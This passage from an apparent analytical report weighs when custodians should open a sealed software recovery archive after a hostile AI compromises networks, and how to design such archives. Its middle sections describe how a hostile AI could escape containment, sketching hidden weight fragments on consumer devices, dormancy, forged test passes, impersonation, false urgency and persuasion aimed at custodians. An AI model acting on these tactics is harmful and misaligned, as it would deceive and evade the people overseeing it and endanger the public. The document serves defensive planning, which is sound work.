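This is a good reason not to leave an archive sealed for decades without making a newer one, but it is a weaker reason to open one quickly during an attack. If the hostile AI can find a serious flaw in three days, it will have found plenty by the time custodians meet, and opening the archive this month instead of next won't prevent that. Defenders could use the extra month before opening to look for flaws in other copies of the archived programs and prepare fixes, provided the programs are public and the defenders still have tools they trust.

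### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and pose no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. They also said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to those standards several years from now, but will now do so in the first half of 2027.

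US agencies had already issued two notices on 2 December. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, in its own notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while three agencies found no immediate and widespread threat in a joint notice.

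This kind of discovery threatens an archive mainly through its digital signatures, which are reliable only if nobody can forge one from the public verification key. An attacker who could do that could pass off tampered files as genuine without stealing a private signing key. Because the companies have not said which algorithms are weak, custodians cannot tell whether their own signatures are affected.

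Even a complete break would not alter a disk in its container. Custodians who have kept its checksum on paper can still confirm that nothing has changed, as long as the method that produced the checksum is sound (the announcement does not say whether it covers any such methods). But custodians would need another way to check updates from outside, and a hospital that received a copy of the archive over a network could no longer rely on the signature to show that the copy was genuine.

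Custodians can repair some of this damage without opening the archive. If they hold a list of its checksums outside the container, they can sign the list again with a newer method. But machines sealed before that method came into use may have no program to check the new signatures, so somebody would have to add one.

Such a weakness does not clearly favour opening the archive early. Opening early would help if the attacker had not yet found the weakness, because copies could be distributed while signatures were still reliable. But an AI that had broken into most of the world's computers might well have found it already, in which case distribution would be dangerous until hospitals had another way of checking what they receive.

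### What the attacker does with the time

Waiting a month also gives the attacker another month to act. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an AI escapes control when it is already capable but still depends on computers that people can identify, because it has not yet spread to backup locations. Later it may control money and physical assets, anticipate attempts at containment, and run in too many places to find them all.

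If custodians are still within that early period, a few unaffected networks might exist now and be gone next week. This is probably the best argument for speed that does not rely on the suffering caused by delay. Its practical weakness is that people also know least about what they are facing in the early period, and custodians could easily mistake a deeply entrenched AI for a new one. The urgency applies even more to containment, which can proceed while the archive stays shut.

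### Irreversible losses on both sides

The case for waiting draws on Arrow, Fisher and Henry, who argued for extra caution before an irreversible step. Economists who applied their reasoning to climate change soon noticed that it can support either acting early or waiting. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities*, considers two things that a government cannot undo: emissions, because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, and spending on equipment to cut them. The first is a reason to cut emissions before the science is settled, and the second is a reason to learn more first.

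Pindyck (2000) makes the same distinction in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. A policy that commits society to spending money it can't recover has an added cost, because it gives up the chance to wait for better information. A policy that prevents permanent damage has an added benefit of the same kind. Standard cost-benefit analysis overlooks both, and neither automatically outweighs the other.

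Opening a recovery archive may destroy the only clean copy, but keeping it shut lets people die and loses opportunities that will not return, such as this year's planting season or the help of an engineer who is still alive. Someone who says custodians should wait to "keep their options open" has considered only the possible loss of the copy.

The waiting model treats the value lost to delay as permanent. It weighs a death this month against the chance of more deaths later. Suppose a successful opening today would save 100,000 lives. With the figures from the original example, opening now would save 60,000 people on average. Waiting a month would save about 80,000, even though 10,000 of the original 100,000 would die before the archive could help them. Waiting saves more people only because the month improves the chance of a clean environment from 60 to 90 percent. If custodians are wrong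 about that improvement, those 10,000 deaths bring no benefit.

In Kolstad's analysis, a step's irreversibility matters today only if people might later want to reverse it. Custodians who lose the archive will regret it if they could have opened it safely next year. But if they would never have been confident enough to open it, they have lost nothing that anyone was going to use, because even a well-protected archive saves nobody if it is never opened.

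### Everyone who would need the archive later

Defenders of waiting can reply that the people who die during a month's delay are some of those alive today, while a spoiled archive would harm everyone who might have depended on it for years to come. The second group seems so much larger that the deaths during the delay could never outweigh the harm to it.

But the two groups overlap, because the people who will most need the archive next year are mostly the people waiting for it now. The same reply would also be just as valid every month. If future people always count for more than present people, custodians should never open the archive, and then it will not help future people either.

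The reply is stronger if it is about time. People would eventually rebuild trustworthy computers without the archive. The first programmers had no clean compiler to start from, and Guix has shown how much engineers can build from a 357-byte seed. But people would lose the time it takes to do the work again. Let R be the number of months they would need to rebuild trustworthy computing after a failed opening, and suppose for now that every month without it does equal harm. As before, q₀ and q₁ are the chances of a clean environment today and next month.

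- If custodians open now, the expected outage is (1 − q₀)R months.
- If they wait a month and then open, it is 1 + (1 − q₁)R months, ignoring the small chance that the archive decays while they wait.

Waiting therefore shortens the expected outage if

(q₁ − q₀)R > 1

If waiting a month raises the chance of a clean environment from 0.6 to 0.9, waiting is better when rebuilding without the archive would take more than about three and a half months. If it raises the chance only to 0.7, rebuilding would have to take more than ten months. Maersk's information security chief thought that its surviving domain controller had saved four weeks at most. With so little time at stake, the company was right to use the controller's drive as soon as it could. Custodians of the last clean software anywhere might face years of rebuilding, so even a small improvement in safety would justify a month's wait.

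Some months of delay would do more harm than others, and the evidence on hospitals and food differs on which are worst. For hospitals, the first few weeks may be the worst, which would strengthen the case for opening the archive immediately. For food, stocks of fuel and fertiliser would soften the first year, and the worst hunger would come later, when a society that had spoiled its archive might still be rebuilding. This supports a short wait at the start, with a rough deadline of planting time, because farmers need fuel and fertiliser by then.

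Anyone using these figures in a real disaster would also have to check where the reports of deaths came from, because a hostile AI might invent or exaggerate them. Custodians may be able to open only part of an archive.

### The Leningrad seed collection

People have faced a similar choice with food instead of software. When German forces cut off Leningrad in September 1941, the city's Institute of Plant Industry held one of the largest seed collections in the world, usually put at about 250,000 samples. The botanist Nikolai Vavilov and his colleagues had gathered them over decades so that breeders could develop better crops. The collection included rice, wheat, maize, peas, peanuts and potatoes, and several tonnes of it were edible.

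The siege lasted until January 1944. Estimates of civilian deaths, mostly from hunger, run from about 600,000 to more than a million. The institute's staff guarded the collection against rats, thieves and frost, and did not eat it. Nine of them starved by the usual count, though some counts are two or three times as high. One of the dead, Dmitri Ivanov, kept the rice collection and died surrounded by thousands of packets of rice. The Soviet police had arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943.

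Most of the collection survived, and after the war Soviet breeders used it to develop crops that farmers grew over a very large area. By that measure the keepers were right, and people often tell their story as a lesson in preserving resources for the future despite present needs.

Eating the collection could have saved the people guarding it, but it would have made almost no difference to the city. In the worst weeks of the first winter, the lowest bread ration was 125 grams a day. If the collection held ten tonnes of food, it could have supplied that ration for one day to 80,000 people, in a city of about two and a half million, or half a kilogram a day to 50 people for more than a year.

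By contrast, an archive's custodians might gain little for themselves by opening it, while a success could restart hospitals and water supplies for millions. The keepers also knew that eating the collection would destroy it, whereas software remains after it is copied, and opening an archive destroys it only if the attacker gets in.

Planting the seeds is a better comparison than eating them. A crop can fail, but a good harvest returns more seed than was planted. The keepers had to take that risk with the potatoes during the siege, because tubers last only about a season in storage. If they had kept every potato in the cellar until the war ended, they would have lost them all.

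They also had a clearer idea of what they were waiting for. A siege ends when one army withdraws, and everyone in the city would know. Custodians may never get such a clear signal that a hostile AI has gone.

The keepers starved beside food they could have eaten, and their decision harmed mostly themselves. Custodians who keep an archive shut would be imposing that sacrifice mostly on hospital patients and hungry families, few of whom would know the archive existed.

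## Why a hostile AI might want the archive opened early

Patients and hungry families would press custodians to open the archive even without a hostile AI's encouragement. The AI might add to that pressure, because an archive opened too early may never threaten it again. It might instead try to keep the archive shut for good. Nobody has documented an AI doing either, but there is reason to expect it because the AI would have an incentive to try, and there is evidence that AI systems and human fraudsters already have many of the skills it would need.

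### What the AI would gain

A sealed archive is a means of recovery that the AI cannot reach. If custodians open it too early, the AI may be able to spoil the contents, copy them or study them for flaws. It gains from the custodians' action, as an air force gains when an enemy fires its few expensive missiles at cheap decoys.

A hostile AI might want the archive opened even before it attacks. Gruetzemacher argues that good preparation can deter an AI from attempting a takeover, because it makes the outcome harder to plan for. He does not discuss archives, but a credible way to rebuild computing would presumably have the same effect. To remove this deterrent, an AI might stage a lesser emergency, such as a ransomware outbreak, in the hope that custodians would open the archive in response.

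This argument assumes an AI that knows or guesses that the archive exists, plans well ahead and has an aim that a recovery would frustrate. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were looking for test answers and would have had no use for such a scheme. The incentive is also weaker if custodians have independent copies, because an AI that tricks them into spoiling one gains little.

### Appearing defeated

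A hostile AI's simplest lure is to go quiet and let people conclude that they have won. Criminals do something similar when the police get close. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fifteen Ransomware Gangs “Retire,” Future Unclear* quotes a security executive on the GandCrab ransomware group, which announced its retirement in 2019. A few months later, a new ransomware called REvil appeared with all the hallmarks of GandCrab. *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters* (2025), by a security company's research team, Unit 42, describes another group's announced retirement as "incredibly short-lived". Experts had doubted that announcement from the start, so an AI would probably do better to announce nothing.

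Gruetzemacher describes how an AI might survive such a silence. Before people contain it, the AI splits up its weights and hides the pieces on many consumer devices. It also leaves behind a small program that has the credentials to reach those devices and monitors the news and other communications. When reports suggest that people are relaxing containment, the program sends a prompt the AI wrote in advance, and the AI starts running again across the devices. It would run slowly and need a great deal of computing, but it would have learned from its first attempt.

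The scenario is hypothetical, and nobody has shown that an AI could carry it out. The AI would have to obtain credentials for a huge number of devices without anyone noticing, which Gruetzemacher says would take long-term planning and great skill in hacking or persuasion. Storage might be less of an obstacle. A 400-gigabyte model split among 10,000 devices would take up only 40 megabytes on each, though the AI would need spare copies of every piece because people lose and replace their phones.

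If such copies existed, news of the archive's opening could restart them, since it would be one of the clearest signs that people thought the danger had passed. Custodians also couldn't conclude from a quiet month that the AI was gone, because networks are just as quiet when it is dormant.

### How a forged result misleads custodians

Custodians would want to test for the AI instead of relying on silence. Let q be their estimate, before the test, of the chance that the environment is clean. Let a be the chance that a clean environment passes the test, and b the chance that a hostile one does. Bayes' rule gives their estimate after a pass:

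new estimate = qa / [qa + (1 − q)b]

Suppose q is 0.6, as in the waiting example, and the test passes 95 percent of clean environments and 30 percent of hostile ones. A pass then raises the estimate to 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.12), or about 0.83, and a failure lowers it to about 0.10.

Suppose that a hostile AI can always produce a pass, perhaps because it controls the machine that reports the result. Then b is 1, and the estimate after a pass is 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.40), or about 0.59. The pass is no evidence of safety, and it even lowers the estimate slightly, because a clean environment sometimes fails the test and a hostile one never does.

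Forgery does harm when custodians don't know about it and still believe the estimate of 0.83. Careful custodians may ask for a second, independent test. Two honest passes would raise the estimate to about 0.94, above the 0.89 at which they should stop waiting in the earlier example. But if the AI controls both tests and forges both passes, the correct estimate is about 0.58, and the second test makes the custodians more confident without giving them any new information.

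Custodians will rarely know whether the AI can forge a result, but they can allow for the possibility. If they think there is a 50% chance that a hostile AI could forge one, b is 0.65 and a pass raises their estimate only to about 0.69. Even if they put that chance at 25%, a pass raises the estimate only to 0.75.

### Exaggerating the emergency

An AI can also make custodians overestimate what they would lose by waiting, without changing their view of the danger. In the waiting example, custodians expect the archive to lose 10 percent of its value if they delay for a month. Waiting is then worth 0.80, and opening now is worth 0.60. If false reports of deaths and shortages convince them that the monthly loss is 40 percent, waiting seems to be worth only 0.53, so they open the archive. Because the actual loss is still 10 percent, they get an expected 0.60 instead of 0.80.

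False urgency also makes evidence seem less important. If custodians believe the monthly loss is 40 percent, the confidence at which they should stop waiting falls from 0.89 to 0.59. They already put the chance of a clean environment at 0.60, so waiting another month for any test result would not seem worthwhile.

A hostile AI can combine smaller lies to get the archive opened early. In the example, a month's effort removes the attacker in three out of four hostile cases, so q rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Custodians who have seen one forged pass start from 0.83, and at the same rate of success they would expect about 0.96 next month. Waiting would still look slightly better, at 0.85 against 0.83. But the AI could then reverse the decision by raising the apparent monthly loss from 10 to just 13 percent, and custodians might not notice an exaggeration that small.

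Fraudsters already use false emergencies. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the agency's internet crime centre, describes "distress" scams in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to these scams in 2025, which is small compared with the $893 million in all complaints that mentioned AI, most of which involved investments. An AI might use a similar method on custodians.

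RAND's exercises suggest that officials would feel the pressure too. In the first part of the scenario, the cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted water, power and vehicles. Smith and colleagues report that participants in all four runs worried about further attacks and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action. Once they learned that rogue AI agents were responsible, all four groups urgently wanted to be able to reset critical infrastructure from backups, even though the AI was still spreading. Most of their preventive ideas were about shutting systems down, so the exercises do not show that they would have opened an archive too soon.

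### Impersonating people whom custodians trust

A false report is more convincing if it seems to come from a minister, a hospital director or another custodian. Such impersonation is already common. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes a scheme, running since at least 2023, in which impostors send text messages and AI-generated voice messages in the name of White House officials, cabinet members and members of Congress. They briefly discuss a subject the target knows well, then ask to move to an encrypted messaging app. There they may ask for money, a copy of a passport, an authentication code that gives them the target's contact list, or an introduction to another person.

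An introduction would be especially useful to an impostor targeting custodians, because the next person would hear from the impostor through someone they know. Impostors can target experienced officials too. Michigan Public's *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials* (2025) describes how someone imitated the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio. A State Department cable said the campaign posed no direct cyber threat to the department, but warned that the impostor might obtain information if any of the targets were compromised.

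In these cases the rest of the communications system was sound, so a suspicious official could check by telephone. Custodians might not be able to do that. Participants in one of the RAND exercises pointed out that a rogue AI like the one in the scenario would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications.

### Offering to help with the restoration

Custodians will need help. They may lack drivers for new machines, updates for old software or people who remember how the archived systems work. A hostile AI could pose as a security company or volunteer engineer and offer to provide that help.

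Fraudsters make similar offers to people who have already lost money. The FBI (2025) reports receiving more than 100 complaints between December 2023 and February 2025 about criminals posing as staff of its internet crime centre. Nearly all the impostors claimed to have recovered the victim's money or offered to help recover it. In one version, a scammer joined online groups for fraud victims, pretended to be a fellow victim and recommended a fictitious "Chief Director" of the centre. The FBI's annual report lists 10,516 complaints about recovery scams in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion, though that sum may include losses from the earlier fraud.

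These scams work because the victims need help and have few other places to turn. After a worldwide compromise, custodians would be in the same position, and they could not simply refuse all outside help.

### How persuasive AI systems are

Any of these lures would work better if the AI could argue well, and current systems can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The people they tried to persuade rated their agreement with a policy before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win large cash prizes. The AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

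In a further experiment, one AI model competed with professional fundraisers from a firm that had collected for Save the Children for seven years. People could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, talking to a fundraiser raised donations by 6.6 percent of the bonus, and talking to the AI raised them by 21.3 percent.

Much of the AI's advantage in the policy debates seems to have come from how many claims it made. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accuracy mattered much less, and listeners' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. Custodians would therefore take a considerable risk if they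 relied on spotting lies in a long and fluent briefing.

A lure has to change what people do as well as what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can do this, in studies of 14,779 British adults. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition, using their own name and email address, by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The effect was mostly among people who already sympathised with the cause, and the AI's success at changing opinions did not predict its success at getting signatures. By analogy, the custodian most at risk may be the one who already wants to open the archive and is looking for permission.

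None of this comes close to a test on custodians. The participants were ordinary people who were paid to take part, and they had little to lose by signing a petition or giving away part of a pound. Custodians would probably decide as a group, under agreed rules, with enormous stakes and a warning that someone might try to deceive them. Those differences should make them harder to persuade, though nobody knows by how much. But the AI would only need to persuade the few people with the authority to open the archive, and it could study them for as long as it liked.

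### Keeping the archive shut

An AI might gain more if custodians never opened the archive. Delay gives it time to spread, and people's containment measures do more damage the longer they last. Hospitals and power companies that cannot get clean software from the archive will also eventually restore their systems from whatever they have, which the AI may have tampered with.

To delay the opening, the AI could feign continued danger. It might run on a few machines where investigators are sure to find it, or leave signs of activity on networks unrelated to the recovery. This could mislead custodians even if the environment in which they plan to open the archive is clean, because an AI confined elsewhere can still produce alarming evidence. In the testing example, a genuine failure lowers the estimate that the environment is clean from 0.60 to 0.10. If the AI can cause a failure whether or not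 the environment is clean, a failure is as uninformative as a forged pass, and the estimate should stay at 0.60. Custodians who trust the result would delay opening the archive unnecessarily.

One false alarm would delay the custodians by a month, but the AI could raise more. At the rates in the waiting example, each month of delay multiplies the archive's chance of surviving by 0.99 and the good it could do by 0.9. After six months of false alarms, an archive that the custodians could have opened safely on the first day would be worth half as much, and after a year it would be worth a quarter.

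The AI could also mislead custodians about how much is lost by waiting. Suppose the true loss is 40 percent a month, but the AI suppresses reports of deaths until custodians believe it is 10 percent. They will wait because they expect waiting to be worth 0.80, when it is really worth 0.53 and opening now would be worth 0.60. Or the AI could appear to be losing steadily. Custodians have a reason to open the archive if the AI seems to be gone already, but a reason to wait if it seems likely to be gone next month. If no real progress follows, waiting is again worth only 0.53.

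Impersonation and offers of help would serve this purpose too. A trusted expert, or someone imitating one, could recommend one more round of checks. A rumour that someone tampered with the archive before it was sealed could be very effective, since custodians might be unable to disprove it without opening the container. The persuasion experiments are as relevant here as they are to early opening, because the AI systems outperformed people on all ten of the policy positions they argued for. However, when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's influence on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. An AI that wants the archive kept shut would therefore have to keep renewing its case, whereas one that wants an early opening has to be convincing for only a few days.

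RAND's exercises show how uncertainty could cause delay without any persuasion. In the first part, the organisers did not tell participants who had launched the attack. Participants thought the United States should prepare to confront China, perhaps around Taiwan, if China was responsible, but would need China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks if rogue AI agents were. They thought they could not do both, so they put great weight on finding out who was to blame.

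The four groups had 50 members, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. They struggled to work out who was responsible even though no AI was trying to mislead them, partly because the scenario gave them no answer. A real crisis might provide better evidence, but the attacker might also plant false clues. Participants did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Opening a recovery archive would not be one of them, because whether that is safe depends on who the attacker is and what it can still reach.

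Feigning danger may be easier for the AI than faking an all-clear. To make good use of an early opening, it has to reach what custodians take out, whereas it can cause delay just by keeping them in doubt, as a hoax bomb threat can empty a school. Custodians might also be inclined to wait, since everyone would know who had lost the archive, while few could say which deaths a delay had caused. On the other hand, public suffering creates demand for an early opening without any deception by the AI.

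### What the AI would prefer

Whether the AI wants the archive opened early depends on what it can reach now, what it expects to reach later and what it needs to survive. The table lists the most likely cases.

| The AI's situation | What it would prefer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It can reach the opened archive now, but people are removing it | Early opening | Its chance to spoil or copy the contents is shrinking |
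| It has dormant copies that need working networks | Early opening, even a successful one | People may relax containment as services return |
| It cannot reach the opened archive now, but it is spreading | Late opening | It may be able to interfere by then |
| It cannot reach the opened archive and does not expect to | No opening | Any opening would help people to recover |

Custodians who knew the AI's situation could work out its preference from the table, but they would hardly need to. If they knew that the AI could not reach the opened archive, they would already know that opening it was safe. Custodians who don't know the situation can try to infer it from what the AI seems to want, but they see only its behaviour, which the AI can choose to influence what they infer.

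### Whether a suspected lure is a reason to wait

Suppose custodians receive a flood of urgent appeals to open the archive and suspect that the AI is behind some of them. Whether this is evidence of danger depends on how many appeals they would expect without the AI, and in a real disaster they would expect many. If urgent appeals would arrive in 80 percent of cases with a clean environment and 90 percent with a hostile one, receiving them lowers the estimated probability that the environment is clean only from 0.60 to 0.57. If they would arrive in just 10 percent of cases with a clean environment, the probability would fall to 0.14. Appeals might be that rare in a clean environment if they mentioned an archive whose existence was supposed to be secret.

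The AI could exploit a fixed rule of waiting whenever there are signs of a lure. If it wanted the archive to stay shut, it could send a few clumsy forgeries in favour of opening it and make sure that custodians caught them. Custodians would then keep the archive shut, believing they had resisted a trap. They could try to anticipate this tactic, but the AI could anticipate that too, and the second-guessing could continue indefinitely.

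A better response is to set aside the suspect evidence and decide on what remains. If a dubious report has raised the apparent monthly loss from 10 to 40 percent, custodians should go back to 10 percent, which in the example means waiting. But if sound evidence had already made them 95 percent sure that the environment was clean, above the 0.89 limit, opening is still the better choice. The suspicion that a hostile AI might want an early opening is a reason to distrust particular evidence, whether that evidence suggests safety or danger, but it is not in itself a reason to wait.

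If custodians can prove, rather than just suspect, that an attacker sent a forged message over a channel they had thought secure, they know that someone hostile can reach that channel. If the recovery depends on that channel, they should lower their estimate of how clean the environment is. Even then, the sender may not be the AI. Human criminals would also have good reason to exploit such a disaster, as they already exploit people who have lost money.

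### Evidence that the AI cannot forge

Guesses about what the AI wants are weak evidence, even when people have plenty of information. In the RAND exercises, the rogue AI never communicated, so participants had to guess its goals to choose a response. They said they needed to better understand what might motivate such a system. In a real case, Anthropic had to withdraw its first confident account of what Claude Mythos 5 believed during its break-ins, even though it had built the model and could study it without time pressure. Custodians would know far less about an AI that was hiding from them.

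Evidence the AI cannot forge avoids this problem, because it is equally informative whatever the AI wants. Even a fairly poor test that the AI cannot influence can be better than an excellent one that it controls. For example, if 80 percent of clean environments and 40 percent of hostile ones pass a crude test, and the AI cannot change those rates, a pass raises the estimated probability that the environment is clean from 0.60 to 0.75. A test with pass rates of 99 and 1 percent would raise it to more than 0.99 if the AI could not forge the result. If a hostile AI can always forge a pass, the same result leaves the estimate at about 0.60.

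Evidence is hard to forge if it passes through no machine that the AI might control, or if it depends on something the AI has had no chance to learn. A custodian who walks into a hospital can see whether the wards have power. A question about a private conversation can expose an impostor. ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones* reports that a Ferrari executive did this by asking a caller about a book recommended by the man the caller was imitating. The FBI recommends a secret word for families, and advises anyone who hears from a supposed official to find that person's number independently and call it.

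These methods assume that most computers have not been compromised. An AI that had read the executive's messages might have known about the book, and one that controlled the telephone network could answer the call to the right number. Custodians would need to agree on their secret words in person, away from any microphone, and keep them off every device. They could also meet face to face before deciding to open the archive, so that the AI could not imitate a voice or exploit its advantage in speed and volume.

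An AI could forge any kind of evidence by deceiving people or paying them to lie. But a human accomplice has to be in the right place, might talk, and cannot be in a hundred hospitals at once. Physical checks of the equipment would make evidence about the archive itself harder to fake for the same reason. Custodians also need evidence that could persuade them to open the archive. If they decide in advance that the AI could have faked every good sign, they will never open it, and an AI that wants it kept shut will not have to do anything more.

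## How to make an opening less final

An engineer might object that an archive doesn't have to be single-use. If one failed opening can destroy the only clean copy, or a reading machine can alter the disk, the builders should have made several copies and chosen a disk that no machine can alter. On this view, the case for waiting applies mostly to badly designed archives.

The objection is right about much of the danger. The argument for waiting assumes that the archive is the only clean source, or that all its copies would fail together, and that custodians could neither detect nor repair a loss. Builders can make those assumptions false for most archived software, but not for anything that has to stay secret. They also have to act before the disaster, because custodians with only one disk must risk it in a reader to copy it.

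### Separate copies

A second copy lets custodians try again if they spoil the first. It doesn't protect against disclosure, since an attacker can learn the same contents from either copy. It also doesn't help if whatever spoiled the first copy can reach the second.

In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, Baker, Shah and colleagues calculated the risk that ordinary faults pose to data kept on two disk drives. The data is lost if the second copy fails before someone finds and repairs a fault in the first. If nobody looks for hidden faults, the chance of loss within 50 years is 79 percent. Checking the drives three times a year reduces it to 0.8 percent, or to 7.8 percent if one fault makes the next ten times as likely.

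For any number of copies, r, their formula is

expected time until all copies are lost = M × (αM / R)^(r−1)

where M is the average time before a copy fails and R is the time needed to repair it. The factor α is 1 if copies fail independently, and closer to 0 the more one failure brings on others. Each extra copy multiplies the expected time by αM/R. If α is so low that a second copy tends to fail before anyone can repair the first, that multiplier is about 1 and extra copies add almost nothing. An attacker who has found a flaw in one copy and goes looking for the others would push α in that direction.

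Distance alone doesn't make copies independent. Baker and colleagues describe a New York data centre destroyed in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its backup across the river took over correctly, but staff could not reach it through the chaos in the streets, and it eventually failed. They also praise the British Library for ensuring that no single administrator can affect more than one copy. They think this probably works better than requiring two people to approve each dangerous step, because in a crisis both may share a mistaken idea.

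For a recovery archive, independence would mean different buildings, custodians and storage media, and preferably different software. If one copy holds a Linux system and another holds an unrelated system with its own compilers, a flaw in one will not necessarily affect the other, and custodians can compare programs built with both sets of tools.

Checking offline copies is harder than checking drives in a data centre. Baker and colleagues warn that handling and reading offline media can damage several copies at once. Custodians with enough copies could set one aside for regular testing and leave the others sealed.

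### Write-once media and the LOCKSS machines

Write-once media stop a reading machine from altering the disk, but the machine can still copy the contents or misreport them. Nor do write-once media protect the system once custodians install it from the disk onto an ordinary drive.

LOCKSS ("Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), a library project that preserves academic journals published on the web, dealt with part of that last problem more than 20 years ago. Each library runs an ordinary PC that stores journals and compares them with the copies held at other libraries. Rosenthal's *A Digital Preservation Network Appliance Based on OpenBSD* describes the version that more than 50 libraries received in January 2003.

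The machine started from a CD and read its settings and keys from a write-protected floppy disk. At every start, it reinstalled all its software in temporary storage, first checking each package's signature against keys that the librarian controlled. If an essential package had no valid signature, the machine stopped and stayed off the network. Its permanent drives held journals and downloaded updates, but it would not run programs directly from them. A librarian could therefore usually remove an intruder by restarting the machine, which took about five minutes.

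Users of the earlier version sometimes forgot to write-protect the floppy, so the 2003 version tried to write to the disk and stopped if the write succeeded. Custodians could run the same test on their own drives with a disposable disk.

Rosenthal acknowledges that an intruder with full control might be able to alter the firmware that starts the PC, disable the signature checks and so survive a restart. Restarting also does not fix the flaw that let the intruder in. The LOCKSS team could send out a repair, and in one drill 96 percent of the machines installed an update within 48 hours. In a worldwide compromise, however, custodians might have no trusted source of repairs.

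Libraries often bought new PCs with network chips that the software did not recognise, so the team kept a stock of very old network cards to post to the libraries. A recovery archive should probably contain a box of such cards.

### Dividing the contents

The simplest way to limit disclosure is to store secrets separately. Builders can make many copies of public source code and compilers, and keep private signing keys and the addresses of other sites elsewhere. An attacker who reads a copy of the software then learns little that would help them attack the rest of the archive.

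Builders can also split a secret so that no single part reveals it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and the builders want any two of three custodians to be able to recover it. They pick a random number, say 4, and calculate 7 + 4, 7 + 8 and 7 + 12. They divide each result by 11 and keep the remainders, which are 0, 4 and 8. Each custodian gets one of these numbers and its place in the sequence.

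Any two custodians can work out that the numbers go up in steps of 4, then count back to 7. A thief who steals only the middle number, 4, learns nothing about the secret, because a 4 in that position is equally consistent with every secret from 0 to 10. Real keys are far longer, but the method is the same.

Builders can choose how many parts to split the secret into and how many are needed to recover it. Suppose there are five parts and any three are enough. If each part independently has a 90 percent chance of surviving, custodians have a 99 percent chance of being able to recover the secret. If an attacker independently has a 10 percent chance of stealing each part, the chance of stealing three or more is below 1 percent.

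Splitting a secret among custodians protects it only while the parts are separate. Once the custodians combine them, the machine they use holds the whole secret and could leak it if compromised. Several people also have to travel and meet during a disaster, which may be difficult.

### Fresh keys and clean reading machines

If each copy has its own private signing key and one key is stolen, custodians can tell people to reject signatures made with that key, then move on to the next copy. Hospitals would need all the verification keys in advance and a trustworthy way to learn which one to reject, such as a message delivered by hand. Separate keys don't fix any flaws in the software the copies share.

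The same reasoning applies to encryption. Baker and colleagues point out that if all copies are encrypted with one key, losing that key makes them all useless.

Many digital certificates used to verify keys expire after a few years, which can also cause trouble. In *Design for Recovery*, Joyner, McCune and colleagues warn that people carrying out a recovery may be tempted to get around this by turning off certificate checks. They consider it safer to leave out expiry dates and keep a list of withdrawn keys.

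Sealing a clean reading machine with the archive removes the danger that custodians will put the disk into a machine the attacker controls. The sealed machine might still fail from age or have a flaw its makers never noticed. Including two machines of different makes in each container would reduce both risks.

Custodians need to know that the equipment for reading the archive works. Joyner and colleagues warn that "untested emergency practices won't work when you need them". A dummy archive with the same kinds of disk and reader but harmless contents would let custodians practise without opening the real one.

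### Opening one copy in stages

Custodians who have several copies and clean readers can risk a small part of the archive at a time. The outline below adapts cyberattack recovery practice, and nobody has tried it against a hostile AI.

1. *Take one copy.* Custodians move it to a site that has no connection with the others, so that anyone who follows it finds only that copy. Before breaking the seal, they write down which results would make them stop.
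2. *Read it on archived equipment.* They read the disk on both archived machines and compare the checksums with the printed ones. They then make a working duplicate on blank write-once disks and put the original away.
3. *Run the duplicate in isolation.* The room has its own power supply and no wireless equipment. Custodians start the system and build important programs with two unrelated sets of tools. Because nothing has come in from outside, a failure here probably means a fault, or tampering from before the archive was sealed.
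4. *Add outside material and watch for interference.* Updates and drivers arrive on disks. Custodians install them on one machine and leave an identical machine alone for comparison. They move the clocks forward, imitate a hospital's network traffic and plant false passwords that no honest program would use. If the machines differ in ways the updates don't explain, they stop.
5. *Connect one small, replaceable system.* This might be the appointment system of a single clinic that can go back to paper. It holds no keys that matter elsewhere, and no equipment from it returns to the isolated room. Custodians regularly remove its drive and examine it on another machine.
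6. *Distribute in batches.* Ten sites receive the software, then a hundred, then a thousand, while at least one copy of the archive stays sealed. Joyner and colleagues recommend building a distribution system that can work as fast as possible and then limiting its speed by policy. Staff can then speed up or pause partway through without switching to an untested system.

Custodians can do most of this while they wait. The first three steps need no contact with compromised networks, and after completing them custodians know whether the software works and have a spare copy. They should postpone mainly the fifth and sixth steps. If the archive is well designed, custodians therefore mainly have to decide how far to open it this month, rather than whether to open it.

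A drawback of the fifth step is that the attacker may notice the new system. Joyner and colleagues warn that premature recovery can tip off an adversary, so custodians should finish making duplicates and choosing where to send them before they connect anything.

### Which checks would hold against a stronger attacker

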